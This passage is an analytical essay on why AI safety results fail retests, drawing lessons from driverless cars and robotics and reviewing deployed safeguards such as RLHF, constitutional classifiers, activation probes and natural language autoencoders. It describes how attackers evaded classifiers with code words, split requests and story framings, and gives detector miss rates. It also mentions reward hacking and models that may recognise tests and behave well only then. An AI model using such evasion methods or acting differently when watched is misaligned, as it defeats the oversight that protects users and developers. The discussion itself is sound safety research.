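Published results fail retests for at least three reasons. The original study may have used poor methods, such as comparing a new technique with one that hadn't been properly tuned. Conditions may have changed, so that a claim that held for one model or set of prompts doesn't hold for another. Or careful researchers may have reached a false conclusion, perhaps through bad luck. Many published defences against misuse have failed when other people tested them harder, and any of these reasons could explain the failures.

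The novelty norm is a good explanation for the first kind of failure. Researchers who propose a new method usually have to show that it beats the old ones, and have little reason to spend weeks improving those. In metric learning, this was enough for a whole field to report progress it hadn't made. Other rewards work the same way. Ren and colleagues list public relations and the competition for grants among the causes of safetywashing, and a company that wants its new model to look safe has a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison, even if it doesn't publish a paper.

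Changed conditions account for more of the failures in safety research, and the novelty norm explains these less well. However careful they were, Betley and colleagues could not have known in 2025 how a model released in 2026 would respond to insecure code. The norm may explain why researchers leave others to find out where a method works, as they did with steering. But novelty is probably also why so many groups retested emergent misalignment. Competition for credit seems to direct retests towards surprising findings, so an ordinary detector that works fairly well may never be retested.

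Clear examples of false claims are harder to find, but Wang and colleagues nearly produced one. Among their first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. This looked like a trade-off between safety and good judgement, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of the possible groups of seven from those 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A team under pressure to publish something new might well have stopped at seven models and reported the trade-off.

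These cases don't show how often safety results fail, because researchers chose to retest them for being famous, surprising or commercially important. The original papers don't help much either, since none of the ten in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent check. For a better estimate, someone would need to repeat Raff's machine learning study with safety papers, preferably using several teams and choosing the papers at random. If 30 of 100 such papers failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between 21% and 40%, which is precise enough to show whether carelessness is common. Most of the work, however, would go into confirming the 70 papers that held up.

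## What robotics shows about the distance from a demonstration to dependable use

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a robot going from first demonstration to dependable use. A computer steered a car across the United States in 1995, but the public could not hail a driverless car until 2020.

### From a cross-country drive to a taxi service

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, drove a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A program called RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). RALPH located the centre of the lane from video of lane markings, road edges, ruts and the car ahead. It controlled only the steering, so the two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*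 notes.

The people in the car had to steer for 50 of the 2,850 miles, or one mile in 57. They took over on newly paved roads without markings, and when shadows or a low sun confused the program. At that rate, someone who drives 30 miles a day would have to steer for about half a mile a day, and would have to watch the road the whole time to know when to take over.

Pomerleau and Jochem found a use where these errors were acceptable. Their company, AssistWare Technology, marketed a version of RALPH that warned commercial drivers when they were drifting out of their lane. A mistaken warning does little harm to an alert driver, just as a false alarm in a pre-release check does a developer much less harm than one on live traffic. They said at the time that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away.

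The 1995 trip had modest backing from the university, AssistWare and Delco Electronics, a car parts supplier. The next major support came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which offered prizes for driverless races across the desert. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, and DARPA announced another a day later. In the second race, held 18 months after the first, 195 teams entered and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course in Nevada. Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes, according to DARPA (2014). The 2007 Urban Challenge added traffic, merging, parking and intersections. Six vehicles finished, with Carnegie Mellon's in first place, according to DARPA's timeline of the event.

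DARPA paid for finishing the course, whether or not the method was new. Teams therefore had good reason to look for failures in methods they already had, and the jump from no finishers to five in 18 months is some evidence that rewarding reliability increases it. But even the winning run was closer to a first demonstration than to a measurement of the failure rate. By the standard arithmetic for trials without failures, 132 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one per 44 miles.

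In 2009 Google began its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet funded the project for most of the following decade, and outside investors joined in 2020. Much of the work was repetitive. Trained operators sat behind the wheel while the software drove, and took over when something looked wrong. Engineers then worked out what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. The company also had detailed road maps, which RALPH's inventors lacked.

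Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Phoenix opening came 11 years after Google started working on self-driving cars and 13 years after six vehicles drove themselves through traffic for DARPA.

By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxi service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so a dependable service can still have trouble with its costs.

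Waymo now expands to new cities much faster than it completed its first launch, but it still goes through the same stages in each one. First a specialist rides along, then employees ride without a specialist, and then the public can ride. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon take the specialists out of its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In early September it was gradually opening driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton.

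### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one trial, they found that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

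Driving those miles would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would require about 96 recorded deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. At that rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. By the end of 2015, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half a percent of the smaller of these two distances. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever they did.

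The calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that this is unrealistic, because nobody would build such a car without many precautions. It makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

Suppose that, after all the engineering and simulation, there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the car is more dangerous than a human driver falls from 10% to about 0.5%. This result depends on the initial 90% being justified, which is the difficult part. Safety techniques have the same problem, because understanding why a detector works reduces the number of trials it needs only if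 that understanding is correct.

Waymo did not wait for 275 million miles. Before each release it relies on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, with test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The mileage comes afterwards, as a check on whether the argument was right. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's own safety data. The company estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Its cars had three, a reduction of 95%. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%, but it varied a good deal by type:

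| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These counts don't account for fault, which probably explains the second row, since even a car that drives very carefully can do little to avoid being rear-ended.

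Waymo chose the methods, though it publishes the data and its researchers have put the methods through peer review. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate, which may not be accurate for each city. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human rate also covers all drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody publishes comparable figures for sober or professional drivers.

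IIHS found similar results in an outside analysis of the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

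Evidence had been accumulating for years by then. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated and human crashes, cites a 2024 study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over only 7.1 million Waymo miles. That distance is long enough to compare injury rates but too short to compare death rates. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an opinion piece from early 2026, found two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider.

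The Argument estimates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so they would have had 2.3 in that distance. The difference between that and Waymo's two is too small to show who is safer. If each vehicle in a crash is given an equal share of the blame, Waymo's total is about half a death, against 1.6 for human drivers, but those numbers are also too small to support a conclusion. The case that Waymo's cars are safer depends on data on injuries and airbag deployments, and on the reasonable assumption that a car that rarely injures people seriously will also rarely kill them.

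Small numbers can also make the cars look dangerous. A report from researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, objected that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case consists of three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times that rate.

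Failures continue even after all this work. In June 2026 a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Cars that share software tend to make the same mistakes, so a single flaw can affect many cars at once, unlike one person's bad driving.

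### Robot arms, short videos and small numbers of trials

Research on robot manipulation (getting robots to handle objects) is closer to academic safety research because university groups do a lot of it and publish what they find. A typical paper describes a new way of training a robot, reports at most a few dozen trials per task, and comes with a video. The video is good evidence that the robot can do a task, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. A video needs only one success, and a robot that folds a shirt successfully one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

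Robotics studies run small numbers of trials because trials take a lot of people's time. Suppose an old method succeeds 60% of the time and a new one 70%. With 20 trials of each, there is about a 31% chance that the new method will tie with the old one or do worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about 356 trials of each method. If a trial takes three minutes, including putting the objects back, somebody has to spend about 36 hours beside the robot to compare two methods on one task.

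Toyota Research Institute did this kind of testing in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a single network trained on demonstrations of many tasks, which researchers can then train further on a new task. The institute compared these models with networks trained on a single task, in about 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The people running the robots did not know which network was in control, so they could not unconsciously help the one they preferred. The order of the trials was random, so that changes in lighting or wear on the robot would not consistently favour one type of network.

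Careful testing showed that training large models on many tasks made robots more successful and more robust, and let them learn new tasks with much less data. It also showed that a normal test can establish little. Even with 50 trials per task, a robot that succeeds 35 times has a true success rate somewhere between about 55% and 82%, and many published improvements in robot learning are smaller than that range.

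Groups can also share the work of testing. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and compare two models at a time without knowing which was which. More than 600 of these comparisons ranked seven models more accurately than conventional testing in one place did. RoboChallenge, another shared test, runs models on physical robots through 30 tabletop tasks. At the start of 2026, its leading model succeeded in about half of its trials, which is often enough to produce impressive videos, but few people would rely on a robot that fails that often.

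Robotics researchers have begun to complain about their own publication incentives. At a 2026 panel on the flood of new papers, described in IEEE RAS's *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, Greg Dudek said that researchers cut one piece of work into "the thinnest possible slices", since students need papers to graduate and committees lack the time to read each one closely. Renaud Detry pointed out that reviewers use much the same criteria for a new algorithm, a benchmark and a validation study, and suggested that these may need separate tracks.

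The panel drew on *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, for which Billard, Detry and colleagues read 347 papers from 2024 on teaching robots by demonstration and judged 69 of them (20%) notable. Many of the others applied neural networks to problems that already had solutions, without comparing the results with those of the older methods. A similar lack of proper comparisons had made progress in metric learning look larger than it was.

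The study also shows that even critics of the novelty norm find it hard to escape. Billard and colleagues counted clear improvements in robustness as notable, but classed papers that mainly refined existing methods as not notable. A study that raised a known method's success rate from 90% to 99% could have fit either category. When the researchers gave a language model the same criteria, it put more weight on new methods and less on practical significance than they did. Reviewers who rely on such models could strengthen the norm without meaning to.

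About two-thirds of the papers reported experiments on physical robots, so lack of contact with the real world was not the main problem. However, 60% used fewer than 100 demonstrations for training, and fewer than 20% measured force, which is very important when a robot touches things. Better incentives might lead researchers to run more trials, but someone would still have to collect the data and pay for the sensors.

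### When humanoid robots will be useful

People who know robotics well disagree by many years about how long the remaining work will take. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem". That September the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both.

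Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as useful. Some humanoids already carry containers in warehouses or work on assembly lines, where engineers can control the surroundings and give the robot one job. A household robot has to cope with slippery stairs, other people's clutter and shirts that are inside out. A robot can practise thousands of times faster in simulation, but friction and soft materials often behave differently in reality. Scientific American argues that humanoids have a harder job than driverless cars because homes vary more than highways.

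The history of self-driving cars gives Brooks some support. Pomerleau and Jochem expected 10 to 20 years, but the first public service without a driver took 25 years to arrive and operated in one metropolitan area. Still, one case is a weak basis for a forecast, and today's researchers have learning methods and computing power that nobody had in 1995. Both forecasts could also be right in different settings, Huang's in factories and Brooks's in kitchens.

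### How far the comparison carries

Driverless cars count against the strongest version of the claim that publication incentives keep techniques from being used. Google and Waymo took 11 years, from 2009 to 2020, to get driverless cars into use. They had money, data and a large commercial reward for success, and their staff could spend a year fixing an unglamorous failure without needing a journal's approval. Changing what academics earn credit for could hardly have removed most of that delay.

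The earlier gap, from 1995 to 2004, is harder to interpret. Jochem recalled that only about two groups in the world were working on such cars at the time of the drive, so more reward for finishing the work might well have helped. But some of the work could not have been finished in 1995 whatever the reward, because GPS gave civilians only approximate positions. Pomerleau and Jochem used it to measure speed.

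Robotics is also slow for reasons that apply much less to software. At three minutes each, 3,000 robot trials take 150 hours of a person's time. If a language model needs ten seconds to answer a prompt, 3,000 prompts take a little over eight hours on one machine, with nobody present, and less than an hour on ten. A university group can therefore test many safety techniques on open-weight models far more thoroughly than it could test a robot. Where nobody has done so, the effort required is a weaker excuse than it is in robotics, and the novelty norm is a more plausible explanation.

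This advantage shrinks when people are trying to defeat the technique. A construction site may confuse a self-driving car by accident, but attackers deliberately study detectors and share what they find. A detector might miss one harmful request in 50,000 until somebody posts a way around it, then miss nearly all of them the next day. A record of 271 million miles driven is strong evidence about the next million if the roads and the software stay much the same. A detector's long clean record is weaker evidence, because attackers can change their methods as soon as they learn how it works.

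Failures are also easier to recognise in self-driving cars than in alignment methods. Crashes leave damage, US regulators require companies to report them, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. There is no comparable count of failures for an alignment method, which is meant to give a model acceptable aims, and running more tests won't help if the model detects the tests and behaves well only when tested.

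The choice of example matters too. Driverless cars are a famous case because Waymo eventually succeeded. General Motors also ran a driverless service, through its subsidiary Cruise. According to The Argument, the programme effectively shut down after one of Cruise's cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had hit and the company lied to regulators about it. Nobody knows how many promising alignment methods would succeed like Waymo if a company spent a decade on them, and how many would fail like Cruise.

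In 1995 people knew that safe driving was possible, because millions of them did it every day. Researchers who want to control an AI system more capable than they are have no comparable example. The history of self-driving cars shows that a sound idea can need decades of expensive work. That is a reason not to dismiss an alignment method merely because it is still unreliable, but it isn't evidence that any particular method is sound.

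## Safety methods that developers put into use

Some safety techniques have gone from a first paper to everyday use much faster than driverless cars did. OpenAI made training on human feedback standard in its products about four and a half years after a paper showed it could be practical. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in words, before publishing the method.

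A few successes show who did the reliability work and why a developer was willing to pay for it, but they don't indicate how many equally good ideas nobody finished.

### Training on human feedback

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. To train a program on such goals, they showed people two short video clips of its behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the program then practised getting a high score from it.

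If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

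"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested training from human comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, but in a driving game it did better than a program trained in the ordinary way, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

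The work by Christiano and colleagues was strictly a first demonstration, since each result with real human feedback came from a single training run. They also found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) documented more cases of programs exploiting errors in the reward model, and studied what happens when people label clips wrongly.

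Applying the method to text took more unglamorous work. An early attempt had produced summaries that the hired labelers liked but the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this mostly by managing the labelers better. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

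Stiennon and colleagues also had to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happened to score well. For a post x and a summary y, the model's reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π_old and π_new are the probabilities of the summary before and during this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become far more likely during training needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries.

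Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to nearly any customer request. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. They ranked up to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave up to 36 comparisons. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. On tasks that called for using only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was a little less toxic than GPT-3 but no less biased.

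OpenAI could do this partly because it had customers, and it trained InstructGPT on requests they had typed into an earlier version. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of these requests, while classification and question answering, the tasks that dominate academic datasets, made up about 18%. Labelers preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time when comparing it with versions of GPT-3 trained on two such academic datasets.

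OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API on 27 January 2022. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The training had at first made the model worse at some standard language tasks, and the researchers largely fixed this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. The fix mattered, OpenAI explained, because techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about are "less likely to be adopted in practice".

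This history fits the view that developers choose what to deploy based on their own needs. OpenAI released InstructGPT without knowing how often it would do something harmful, and acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse. When a request was potentially harmful, the labelers whose choices trained the model put helpfulness first. The technique made the product much better, so OpenAI had a good reason to adopt it before anyone had shown that it was a reliable safeguard.

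The complaint about novelty applies less well here. Researchers worked on the same idea for five years, and each time they published a new paper because they had moved to a harder kind of task. But they worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were willing to pay dozens of contractors, and a doctoral student might not have had that option. Defenders of novelty can point out that Christiano and colleagues had no product in mind in their 2017 paper. They cited concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and tested their method on video games.

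Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training on feedback from people or other AI models is now the first line of defence against misuse. They add that it isn't robust enough to prevent all misuse, so developers also run detectors.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect help with weapons of mass destruction, are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training examples, so it could respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. One classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

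This version was robust but hard to deploy, because it needed 23% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.38%. Further attacks also revealed a weakness in having two separate detectors. People split a request into pieces and scattered them through computer code, or got the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A detector that receives only the answer can't decode those words.

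Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. They reduced the compute by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger classifier. In the final version, an activation probe does the first check and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

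| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold saving is relative to the expensive exchange classifier. Compared with the old pair, the final system is about 29 times cheaper.

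Most of the drop in refusals seems to have come before the redesign. The old pair's refusal rate was already down to 0.073%, a fifth of the rate in the first paper, when Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems. Anthropic had evidently made a known design much more usable, but the later paper is mostly about the new designs that followed.

The evidence that the final system is also more robust than the old pair is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme had also broken the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

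The first paper came out in January 2025, and the final system was tested on real traffic that December. Anthropic's staff did most of the work, with paid attackers recruited through the security company HackerOne. British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, also attacked various versions. The work was urgent because Anthropic's own policy required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. In 2025, as Kramár and colleagues note, the company could not rule out that its models had become able to do this.

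This case shows that a developer with an urgent need can finish a technique quickly, regardless of what academics get credit for. It also shows that making a technique reliable can require new ideas. Anthropic wanted a cheaper detector that refused fewer harmless requests, and its researchers had to invent a different kind of classifier and a new way of training probes to build one. Much of their reliability work could therefore be published as new research.

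### Activation probes

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contains. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total is a sign that some property is present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

Probes need little computation because they use internal states that the model has already computed to answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes recognised conversations in which significant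 harm was possible about as well as medium-sized language models did, with about a millionth of the computation. They also reported that the probes worked well on varied real-world data unlike their training data.

Google DeepMind wanted probes to catch people using Gemini for cyberattacks, and ran into a problem with long prompts. An ordinary probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose that a prompt of 100,000 tokens consists mostly of harmless computer code, with a harmful request of 100 tokens somewhere inside. If the harmful tokens score +5 and the others −1, the average is

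(100 × 5 − 99,900 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.994

The average is almost the same as it would be without the harmful request, so the probe misses the request. The highest score is still 5, however long the prompt is.

Using the highest token score causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest average. In the example, ten harmful tokens in a row still average +5, while a single +5 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.4. Their probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

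They compared this probe with simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to look for cyberattacks:

| Detector | False alarms, short harmless prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
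| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues combined these errors into one figure, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The chosen probe had an overall error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Another of their probes had an error of 2.50% in the main results, slightly worse than Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperformed all the language models. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranking could easily change.

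The best results came from a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix puts the share of cases sent to Flash at about 3%, which would make the cascade cheaper still. Anthropic, working on a different problem, also found that a probe and a separate classifier work better together, partly because they make different mistakes. This is a useful kind of replication, though unplanned, because two competing companies reached the same conclusion with their own models and data.

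Kramár and colleagues admit that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as parts of stories, and the chosen probe missed 42% of them. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over a conversation. Google deployed probes anyway. This seems reasonable to me only because probes take little compute and add to other defences. They are worth having to stop careless misusers, but would be a poor choice as the only safeguard.

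Google deployed probes nine years after Alain and Bengio's paper, but for most of that time no chatbot could give much help with a cyberattack. Researchers began adapting probes into safety monitors around 2023, and the work went fairly quickly from then on. The delay is therefore weak evidence that rewards for novelty held probes back.

The long-prompt problem is better evidence for that complaint. McKenzie and colleagues had reported good results on unfamiliar data, yet probes that averaged their scores missed nearly every attack in Google's longest prompts. A university group could have discovered this without Google's user traffic by hiding harmful requests in long documents and running an open-weight model on them. Fixing the problem was more expensive than finding it. Training directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and avoiding that expense required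 a new design.

Google also automated part of the search for that design. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 kinds of probe and found one about as good as the researchers' own. When the researchers used it to find attacks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Automation can greatly reduce the effort of reliability work, but people still have to check what earns a high score.

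### Natural language autoencoders

Probes detect only what researchers train them to detect. Sparse autoencoders can reveal things researchers weren't looking for, but their outputs take skill to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its newer method as a way to get plain text instead.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives one of the model's internal states, a long list of numbers h, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original numbers. If its answer is ĥ, training makes the average squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. They report success as

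fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average internal state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The idea is that if the numbers can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of the same information. But the formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the passages leading up to each internal state, then penalised the writing copy for drifting too far. They also checked for a hidden code by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. None of these changes made the reconstruction much worse, so most of the information is probably in the text's ordinary meaning.

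Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before publishing the paper on 7 May 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's explanations repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, well before the prompt gave any good reason to think so. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

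The audits also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its internal states described the situation as a constructed scenario. Nobody can check directly what the model had recognised, so the researchers varied how realistic the situations were. Signs of test recognition in the explanations were rarer in more realistic situations, as expected if the method works.

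The explanations are often wrong about details. For example, they may name a particular Korean king when the text is about Korean history in general. More training did not make such errors rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and to confirm anything important by another method.

A more basic problem, found in later tests, is that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an explanation is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained autoencoders for a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, but replaced the initial summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed the internal states almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The versions Anthropic used started from sensible summaries,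 and it checked its main findings in other ways, but a developer that relied on the score alone could be badly misled.

Of the four techniques, this one is the best example for defenders of novelty. Better testing of older tools would probably not have produced readable explanations, and the new idea was useful almost at once. It also shows that an unreliable method can be useful in a pre-release check, where a false lead wastes only some of a researcher's time. People who worry about the novelty norm can reply that the fairly simple test with implausible statements came only after the method had influenced decisions about real products.

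### What people outside the companies added

Developers did most of the reliability work on all four techniques, but others contributed. Google's chosen probe combines two ideas from other groups. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced the use of the highest average over a run of tokens, and other researchers, while testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful, had introduced probes that learn how to weight tokens. Google's paper appeared about seven months after McKenzie and colleagues first posted theirs. At least one researcher outside Anthropic, Chalnev, independently developed a method very similar to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders at about the same time.

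These contributions suggest that academic incentives do affect deployment. If McKenzie and colleagues had worked on something else, Google might have taken longer to find a good design. But outsiders mostly supplied new ideas, which the current system already rewards. Independent testing depended on what the companies made available. Anthropic released code and trained autoencoders for open-weight models, which let outsiders test how robust the method was, but outsiders had no access to the traffic that Anthropic's classifiers screen.

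## Safety methods that were dropped or never adopted

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into many components in the hope that each has a readable meaning. In March 2025 the team made this research a lower priority, partly because simple activation probes were better at recognising harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders were properly compared with the alternatives, whereas impact measures, which penalise an AI system for side effects, never got far beyond simulated worlds.

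### How a sparse autoencoder works

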